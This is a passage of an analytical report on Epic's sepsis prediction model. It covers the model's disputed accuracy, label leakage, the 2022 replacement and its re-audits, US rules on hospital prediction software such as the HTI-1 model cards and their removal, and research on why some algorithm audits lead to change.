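Epic's better argument was that the alternatives were worse. Many hospitals had been screening for sepsis with SIRS, a short checklist of signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or an abnormal temperature. Patients can meet the criteria for many reasons other than sepsis, including labour. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two Epic clinicians wrote that the model identified more patients correctly than SIRS and raised fewer alerts. Emily Barey, Epic's nursing informatics director, later told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model found about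 10% more patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 27% fewer patients. These figures came from Epic's own analysis, but Bennett's results also suggest that a hospital could have been using something worse than Epic's model.

The company said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. In its post, it specified that details of the model's development were available to organisations that used Epic. This excluded patients and outside researchers.

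Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and that the model had learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis.

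The definition of sepsis also affects how useful the alerts appear. In Colorado, where Bennett and colleagues used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, 18% of stays involved sepsis and 44% of flagged patients had it. If 7% of patients had sepsis, as in Michigan, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 21% of flagged patients had it.

### Repeating the doctor's suspicion

The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon. The order raises the patient's score, because patients with such orders in the training data often turned out to have sepsis, and the model sends an alert at 12:15. By evening the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation study counts the alert as a correct prediction made several hours in advance, although the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

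Researchers call this *label leakage*, because the inputs contain information about the answer. The X-ray models had a similar problem, since the chest drains in the images also revealed what a doctor had already decided.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked for the first sign that a doctor suspected it: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

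| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the doctor's first order, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The 0.87 figure includes scores calculated after the patient developed sepsis, when a prediction is useless.

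Not all of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from leakage, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that early prediction is hard for both models, and that dependence on doctors' actions probably made it harder for Epic's. The researchers offered the model's use of data on antibiotics as a hypothesis, but did not test this directly by retraining the model without that data.

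### The 2022 version

Epic released a second version to customers in August 2022, replacing the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110, and gives an estimate for each group. Boosting trains one small tree after another, each on the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their estimates. Unlike the old formula, such a model can easily give a fast pulse more weight for some kinds of patients than for others.

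Epic selected 66 inputs from about 900 candidates. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, based on company documents, reported that the new version would rely less on antibiotic orders. The inputs still included medication data.

The new version also predicts sepsis under a different definition, an international consensus called *Sepsis-3*. In practice, researchers check the patient's record for both a suspected infection, shown by a culture and antibiotics ordered close together, and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure.

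Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, did this with about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Epic supplied the model's structure and list of inputs. The hospital group matched each input to its own records, trained the model and then ran it for months without showing the scores to staff. Training on local data should help with a fault in the first version, whose performance varied from one hospital to another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes this variation in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals.

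### Why Epic replaced the model

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on the new model had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The spokesperson did not credit Epic's critics, and said the company built the model because new tools bring "opportunities to use them to better serve our customers". On the change of definition, the spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when Epic developed the first model. That is plausible, since the training data ended in 2015 and the definition came out in February 2016. But the definition was public by the time the Colorado hospitals licensed the model in 2017.

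STAT's *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny* (2022) presented the change as following STAT's own investigations, which had reported high rates of false alarms. The overhaul did come after those investigations, but that does not prove they caused it.

If Epic's date is correct, the Michigan study cannot have started the project. Similarly, IBM had begun its new face model before the Gender Shades auditors contacted it. But Epic worked on the replacement for another 14 months after the study appeared, and three of its changes matched problems that outsiders had raised: the definition of sepsis, the use of antibiotic orders and the poor fit at new hospitals. A routine update might have addressed one of these by chance, but probably not all three. Epic also had private reasons to act. One of its employees had helped write the 2019 paper, so the company knew by then that the alerts could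 come late. The published criticism probably influenced the design and made a replacement more urgent, but the evidence does not show how much.

### Tests of the new model

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest re-audit. The study followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting at each one when it switched to the new model. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients, which rules out a change in patients as the reason for any difference in performance.

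The new model did better at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old model's was between 0.65 and 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the new model found 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
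| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Most of the new model's alerts were still false. Out of 1,000 encounters in Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis, and the new model would flag 25 of those patients and about 160 without it. The 2021 study found almost the same number of false alarms per 1,000 stays, though it used a different definition of sepsis and had a different mix of patients. Compared with the results of that study, the new model mainly improved the share of cases found, from 33% to 60%. At the same 60% sensitivity, the old model had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% across the four sites, or roughly six to 13 false alerts for each true one, compared with three to seven for the new model.

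The 60% sensitivity does not cover all patients with sepsis, as the last row of the table shows. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity at Michigan's hospital to about 42%. Some of these patients were probably so obviously ill on arrival that staff did not need a prediction.

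The model worked best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay is harder to predict because those patients have other serious problems that produce similar readings.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. That is far above the 0.47 that Kamran's team found for the old model, although the two studies used different criteria for sepsis.

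This evidence still has a weakness, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked does not count as a missed case. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a doubtful case into a "correct" prediction. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

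Epic's own figures for the new model have held up better than those for the old one. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its three validation sites, which is in the lower half of the range the outside researchers found.

### One score for each patient or one for each prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.86 when measured per patient but 0.62 when measured per prediction, so a hospital could still be disappointed by the model despite the higher figure.

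The per-patient method, which most medical studies use, reduces each stay to one score. For a patient who develops sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it is the highest score of the whole stay. For each hour of the stay, the per-prediction method takes the highest score of the past two hours and checks whether sepsis began within the next eight.

A hypothetical patient's score passes the threshold soon after admission, stays high for six hours, and then falls. It passes the threshold again two days later, four hours before sepsis begins. The per-patient method records only one success, while the per-prediction method also counts the six hours of false warnings on the first day.

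Length of stay adds to the difference. In Boston, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, because many were emergency patients who soon went home. Those with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days. A patient who leaves within hours has few chances to get a high score, which makes the model look good at recognizing patients without sepsis.

The positive predictive value also fell, from 14.5% per patient to about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, so a false alert early in the stay could silence a correct one later. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance.

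Which method is better depends on how staff use the predictions. A team that puts patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay can use the per-patient figures, since it makes one decision about each patient. The per-prediction figures are closer to the experience of a nurse who must respond to every pop-up.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the version that Epic ships, without training it on the hospitals' own data, and they expected local training to improve it. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham. In 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction. Local training may explain part of the difference from Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62, but the method of calculation probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so predicting higher risk soon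 after arrival, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's AUROC.

Easy cases also raised the model's overall score at Mass General Brigham. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75 per patient.

Dutta and colleagues' main purpose was to compare three definitions of sepsis. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, the basis for Medicare's hospital quality reports, which looks for signs of inflammation together with organ damage. The third was the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that requires organ damage and a longer course of antibiotics. The scores and patients were identical, and the threshold was 9 for the two right-hand columns:

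| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC per patient | Positive predictive value | Median warning, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, because fewer patients meet its criteria. A vendor or a critic could therefore choose the definition that best supports their case. The old dispute between Epic and the Michigan researchers was partly about this choice of definition. For the same reason, comparing the 0.63 of 2021 directly with the 0.82 or 0.89 of later studies is not a sound way to measure progress. The side-by-side test at four health systems avoids this problem, and the new model still performed better.

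This study's results are less clear than the four-system study's on whether the model detects sepsis before doctors suspect it. Excluding scores from after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

### Hospitals that kept the old model

Epic told Dutta's team that, as of May 2025, 125 health care organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that, by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Unless some organisations appear in both counts, fewer than half had the better model three years after the release. Epic did not give the number of hospitals on the old version, so the share of patients it covers is unknown.

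The University of Michigan was slow to switch, even though its own researchers had published the finding. All four health systems in the 2026 study used the old model for live alerts until they installed the new one. Oregon installed it around the end of August 2023, MetroHealth in October 2023 and Emory in August 2024. Michigan's data begin on November 11, 2024, more than three years after the finding was published.

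The work involved probably explains much of the delay. Microsoft corrected its face software in the cloud, so customers did not have to retrain anything. A hospital that follows Epic's advice has to match dozens of inputs to its own records, train the model, test it silently and choose a new threshold. It can't reuse the old threshold, because hospitals had set the first version at about 6, while the threshold that found 60% of cases with the new one ranged from 14 to 37 at the four health systems. Small hospitals may not have anyone who can do this work, and the old version keeps running without any effort.

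Some hospitals adopted the original model after its faults were well known. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, turned it on across its hospitals on December 4, 2022, almost 18 months after the Michigan study and about four months after the replacement came out. Harris Health may have planned the installation before the replacement existed.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's performance during 2023 in the emergency departments of two Harris Health hospitals. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, so they probably differed from those in Epic's training data. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters, or about 20 a day. Sepsis followed within six hours in only 550 of these, fewer than two a day. On that measure, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive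 value was 7.6%.

The positive predictive value rises to 31.4% if an alert counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay. But half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic already offered a better model when these patients were in hospital. Ostermayer and colleagues did not run the new version on them, so it is unknown how many more cases it would have found in Houston. In a separate study, Dutta and colleagues compared the two models in the emergency department at MetroHealth, another hospital that serves many poor patients. They report an AUROC of 0.90 for the new model and 0.77 for the old.

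Other hospitals turned the old alerts off, according to STAT. This ended the false alarms without any work on a new model, but the hospitals also lost whatever benefit the alerts had.

### Effects on patients

The best evidence that Epic's software can help patients comes from the first version. MetroHealth ran a randomized trial in its emergency department. Some patients received standard care, while for others the software also warned staff and notified a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 598 sepsis patients. The warnings cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the 28 days after arrival, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

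Randomization makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of different years. But the trial tested the model and the pharmacist's involvement together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Barey told Siwicki that the result came from "people, process and technology working in concert". MetroHealth also ended the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate the measured effect. And the old model was more accurate in that emergency department than it had been in Michigan.

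Other evidence on the first version is weaker or less favourable. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared patients at one centre before and after it began using the score, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. They called the study hypothesis-generating. Dutta and colleagues point out that it identified patients from billing codes. They add that staff who are looking harder for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody receives better treatment. Epic has cited customers who reported a 20.6% fall in sepsis mortality, a figure open to the same objection. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

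There seems to be no published study of patient outcomes for the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure an effect on deaths. In the tests at Mass General Brigham and at the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle's team studied, staff could not see the model's scores, so the scores could not affect treatment.

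## United States rules on hospital prediction software since the sepsis findings

Three federal policies now affect software like Epic's sepsis model. The FDA has explained when a prediction tool counts as a medical device, which it would regulate. Since January 2025, a second agency has required vendors to disclose facts about their tools, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. An anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to look for tools that could lead to unfair treatment of some patients. None of these policies requires hospitals to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients.

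### When a sepsis alert is a medical device

Congress limited the FDA's power over this kind of software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A law firm's briefing, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, lists four tests that software must pass to escape regulation as a device:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
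3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Imaging products fail the first test. A sepsis model that works from patient records is more likely to have trouble with the last two.

The FDA interprets the tests in guidance, which sets out the agency's views but is not legally binding. One example of a device in its 2022 guidance was software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts staff. The agency revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. According to Cooley, the new version still treats software as a device if its recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours. Sepsis alerts are meant to get antibiotics to patients within hours, so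 they seem to remain regulated as devices.

The FDA's concern is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. A doctor who has a week to decide on a treatment can look up the reasons for a recommendation, but a nurse who gets a pop-up alert while caring for ten other patients probably can't. A hospital that had the weights of Epic's first version could in principle work through a score by hand, but the decision trees in the replacement are harder for a doctor to check. A vendor that improves its model by switching to decision trees may therefore weaken its claim to an exemption.

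The 2026 revision relaxed two other points. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation, but a single recommendation is now acceptable in some cases. The FDA also no longer treats every risk score as a reason to regulate. One new example is software that estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results, lifestyle and demographic details. Doctors usually have time to consider such an estimate, so the example does not help vendors whose scores call for same-day antibiotics.

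The sepsis findings do not seem to have shaped the FDA's guidance on automation bias. Cooley points out that the agency supports its concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The evidence is thin, but the sepsis studies could not have replaced that article, because they measured how often the model was wrong without measuring how often staff followed its wrong predictions.

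Guidance also has little effect on a particular product unless the FDA acts on it. In April 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which its maker, Prenosis, described as the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis to receive FDA authorisation. By then Epic had released both versions of its sepsis model, the first of them six years earlier. So the FDA's view that sepsis alerts are devices did not keep Epic's model off the market, and it was not why Epic replaced the first version.

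### The duty to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Vendors join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A change to the certification requirements therefore affects almost every hospital, including those that use Epic.

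In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a rule change known as HTI-1. ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) gives January 1, 2025 as the start date for the new decision support requirements. From then on, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users, including who built and funded it, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) also lists the external validation process and the update schedule. People in the industry call a summary of these facts a "model card" and often compare it to a nutrition label.

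Vendors also had to analyze each tool's risks, reduce them and set up internal oversight. They had to review this work every year and publish a summary.

A card for Epic's first sepsis model could have listed the age of its training data and how Epic had identified sepsis, which might have prompted buyers to test the model locally. But Epic's customers could already get such details, and the public would not have seen the card.

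HTI-1 required disclosure but did not set an accuracy standard. ONC (2024) described the problem as a "market failure" in which buyers lacked information about the software. It considered performance standards but thought they would be much more burdensome, and unsuitable while research was still changing the field. It also rejected a voluntary database because vendors with poor results would have reason to stay out.

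The final rule was a compromise. Vendors always had to state basic facts such as the intended use, but they had to report external validation results only if these existed, and could otherwise mark them as missing. A vendor could therefore comply while selling a model that nobody outside the company had ever tested, although a buyer who checked would see that the results were missing.

ONC used sepsis detection as one of two examples when it estimated the benefits of HTI-1. It expected savings of up to $3 billion over ten years as hospitals moved to models that caught more cases. The example connects the rule to the problem the Michigan researchers had described, but it does not show that their study prompted the rule. ONC's stated reasons were broader and included its legal duties, the lack of information in the market, and presidential orders on AI and racial equity.

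The estimated costs were much smaller than the estimated benefits. ONC estimated that a vendor would spend between 0 and 800 hours a year keeping the facts up to date for each product, at $127.82 an hour. The upper figure comes to about $102,000 per product, or $31 million a year if all 301 affected products needed that much work. Building the feature and managing risks would cost extra. Even so, a benefit near $300 million a year from sepsis alone would have justified substantial costs. That benefit depended on hospitals reading the cards and then choosing better models, whereas vendors would bear the costs either way.

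### Why the government decided to remove it

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after the disclosure duty began, the government proposed to abolish it. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) gives several reasons.

The office argued that nobody was using the information on the cards. Vendors had reported that most clinical staff had neither the time nor the technical background to use it, and the office had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of it. It had also found no evidence that the cards had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that the benefits predicted in 2024, including the $3 billion from sepsis, were not appearing.

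The office also accepted a complaint that HTI-1 treated companies unequally. The rule applied to vendors of certified record software but not to technology companies that sold similar tools separately. The office said it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike.

The remaining reasons were political and economic. President Trump had revoked the orders on AI and equity that HTI-1 cited, and had told agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. Vendors said the requirements were expensive and discouraged innovation. They complained, for example, about a related requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of patient data. The set included the type of a patient's phone number, which is unlikely to predict much.

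The argument about lack of use is the most important of these, because a card can't protect patients if nobody reads it. But the evidence for it was weak. The proposal cites an April 2025 letter from the vendors' trade association, whose members had to pay for compliance, and the letter was written less than four months after the duty began. The vendors were also best placed to count how often people opened the information, since it appeared in their own software, but the office cited no such counts. The absence of published research after one year is also unsurprising, because studies take a long time to carry out and publish. The estimate of sepsis benefits covered ten years, and a hospital can spend many months preparing to replace a model.

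The proposal did not respond to the sepsis research. Its discussion of predictive tools cites presidential orders, earlier rules and the vendors' letter, but no study of how a model performed in a hospital.

There is some indirect evidence about the effect of the government's rules. Many health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, eight months after vendors had to make the cards available, so disclosure had evidently not persuaded them to switch. But switching takes time and staff, so the delay is better evidence that information alone has limited effect than that nobody had read the cards.

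### The final rule and the objections

The office published the final rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 requirements and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). One of the seven is the section on predictive tools, which loses the requirements to display the 31 facts, manage risks and keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

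The headline saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, most of which is unrelated to AI. It is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the final rule's effective date as December 28, 2026, with three amendments following on January 1, 2027. The change to predictive tools takes effect on December 28. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had tied that change to the final rule's effective date, and Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) also gives December 28. Vendors must comply with the disclosure requirement until then, when it will have lasted four days short of two years.

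ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the cuts as a way to free vendors' time for what hospitals need and to bring new competitors into the market. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record software, welcomed the adoption of several of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention AI.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the people who needed them were the hospital staff who choose software, negotiate contracts and investigate safety problems, and that the government had looked for the wrong readers. Doctors on shift were never likely to study a model's training data. The other staff could use a card before a tool went live and again later to compare the vendor's promises with the results.

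This is a good answer to the point about busy clinicians, and it fits how Mass General Brigham prepared Epic's second version long before nurses could see any scores. But the proposal had also said there was no evidence that administrators used the cards, and an argument about who should read them is not evidence that they did. A survey of hospital AI committees in 2025 would have been more useful than either side's assumptions, and the government could have asked for one before it decided.

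The office acknowledged that transparency has value but said algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Many of the tools in record software fall outside the FDA's definition of a device, though, and the anti-discrimination rule deals with only one kind of error.

### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. In 2024 the health department issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart.

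Since May 2025, this rule has required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using these tools will lead to discrimination. HTI-1 had placed its duties on vendors instead. ONC was still relying on the anti-discrimination rule in October 2026, when it removed the cards.

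The two rules worked better together because a small hospital usually can't tell from a score what went into it. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose whether a tool used demographic data and whether anyone had tested it for fairness, so the hospital could look up the information the anti-discrimination rule required it to seek. From December 28, the hospital will have to ask the vendor, which may not answer. What counts as a reasonable effort under that rule may then depend partly on what vendors are willing to disclose.

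The rule also does little about models that are inaccurate but not discriminatory. A hospital could keep using a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every racial group, among men and women, and at every age without breaking this rule. A model that misses half the cases in one group and 80% in another could be a violation, but the hospital would have to compare the groups to know, even if the model used no demographic data. The duty to search for particular inputs might not lead the hospital to make that comparison.

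### Who has to find a poor model now

Vendors remain responsible for devices that the FDA regulates. From December 28, makers of other prediction tools will have no federal duty to tell hospitals how they tested a model or to keep monitoring its performance. Hospitals can still insist on both. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to get such a clause, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier may not.

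Finding errors is therefore mainly left to hospitals, and many were not doing it before the rules changed. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models. Among those hospitals, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. 79% had got at least some of their models from the company that supplied their record software, so these were largely the kind of tools that HTI-1 later covered.

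Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures probably overstate how much testing they do. A hospital could reasonably have answered yes after testing only one of its ten models, and a single test before installation would not show whether a model got worse later. The survey also predates the cards, so it can't show whether they encouraged more testing.

Reviewing a tool's output can be informative if someone keeps the results. *Nonalgorithmic* describes WISeR, a pilot scheme in which Medicare uses AI vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. The 58% is not an error rate, because some of those requests may have been doubtful cases that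 the software was right to refer to clinicians. But the government can investigate why the software didn't approve them, and in the first three months Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors.

No federal body collects comparable records on sepsis alerts. A hospital that wanted them would have to validate the model itself, as the Michigan researchers did. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. A poor independent hospital that buys its model from a vendor is the least likely to notice when it fails, and after December 28 the hospital will also lose its right to see the vendor's model card.

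## Why some findings were acted on and others were not

Microsoft nearly closed the accuracy gaps in its face software within about six months of a private warning, but Northpointe rejected ProPublica's finding and seems to have left COMPAS unchanged. Researchers have offered many explanations for such differences, including how easily outsiders can test a product, who suffers from its mistakes, what a repair costs and whether a court can order one. Two studies have looked for patterns across many cases, and their conclusions can be tested against what happened with risk scores, face recognition and hospital software.

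### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to stop organisations from using algorithms that critics considered harmful. By the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. "Abandonment" here includes dropping a system before anyone has used it.

One campaign opposed a new algorithm in Arkansas that sharply cut the hours of home care some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. One of the people affected asked the state in writing to turn it off, and no official could explain the cut. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it.

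Johnson and colleagues divide such campaigns into six phases:

1. Discovery: the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics collect evidence, for instance through an audit or a request for public records.
3. Dissemination: they spread it through the press, social media or protests.
4. Dialogue: the algorithm's owner answers, or refuses to.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone.
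6. Death: the owner stops using the algorithm and deals with its past effects, or fails to.

Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones. The last phase often disappointed the critics. Most owners did not reconsider decisions they had already made with the algorithm, so its wrongful rejections stood. British exam boards were an exception and replaced every school-leaving grade that an algorithm had adjusted. A product that one customer abandons can also remain in use elsewhere. When Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, its maker still had contracts with other cities. The company renamed itself Geolitica a month later.

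The researchers also compared quick campaigns with slow ones and identified seven factors that seemed to matter. Four concern the algorithm and its owner: whether the people it affects are also its users, what the owner wants from it, how many other processes depend on it, and whether the public knows about it. The other three are whether outsiders can test it, how visible the criticism is, and how willing regulators and lawmakers are to act.

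The 60% success rate in Johnson and colleagues' sample is not a reliable estimate for campaigns in general. The researchers drew on cases they knew from research, three databases of AI incidents, and suggestions from experts, including members of a group that opposes surveillance technology. They then chose cases from different fields that had left enough public documents to reconstruct the events, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new themes. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but well-documented campaigns are probably unusual.

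If critics publish 1,000 findings and 100 of them end in withdrawal, the true withdrawal rate is 10%. But if 60 of those 100 cases are well documented and only 40 of the other 900 are, a researcher who picks well-documented cases will find a rate of 60%.

The count of 24 is also hard to interpret. It includes any product that at least one customer dropped, even if dozens of others kept it. A repaired product counts as not abandoned, so Epic's replacement of its sepsis model would be counted the same way as a vendor's refusal to do anything. Johnson and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's ban on Rite Aid's face recognition as an example of abandonment forced by law, although the company said it had switched the system off three years before the ban.

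The seven factors are best treated as hypotheses, because they come from a close reading of public documents rather than a statistical comparison. The researchers suspect that some owners had other reasons for their decisions, such as pressure from shareholders.

### Why academic audits often have no visible effect

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and found that the effect of such work was often unclear. One reason is that academics mainly want to publish. Among papers that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in the abstract, while about a third mentioned bias. Few of the papers contained a request for change. Another reason is that effects can take years to appear, so a paper that has an effect may look ignored at first.

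The academic audits with the most observable effects publicly named their targets and drew attention from journalists, activists and regulators. Birhane and colleagues recommend that auditors state which product they are testing and what they want its owner to do. They contrast this with an audit commissioned and scoped by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. Critics found the result too general to support specific demands. HireVue did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

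Birhane and colleagues rate journalists' audits as the most effective, but the comparison is uneven. They compare hundreds of ordinary academic papers with the work of two prominent news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup. Their search also left out general science journals and most medical ones, where the studies of Epic's sepsis model and of Moleanalyzer pro appeared. And they count influence on later research as an effect, so ProPublica's COMPAS investigation rates as a great success for changing how researchers think about fairness, although that has not helped the defendants whom COMPAS scores.

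### Where each case stopped

The table compares the main cases on the five questions that distinguish findings that drew only a reply from those that led to a better outcome. For PATTERN, the vendor is the Department of Justice.

| Finding | Vendor replied? | Product changed? | Deployers installed it? | Re-audit confirmed it? | Outcomes improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
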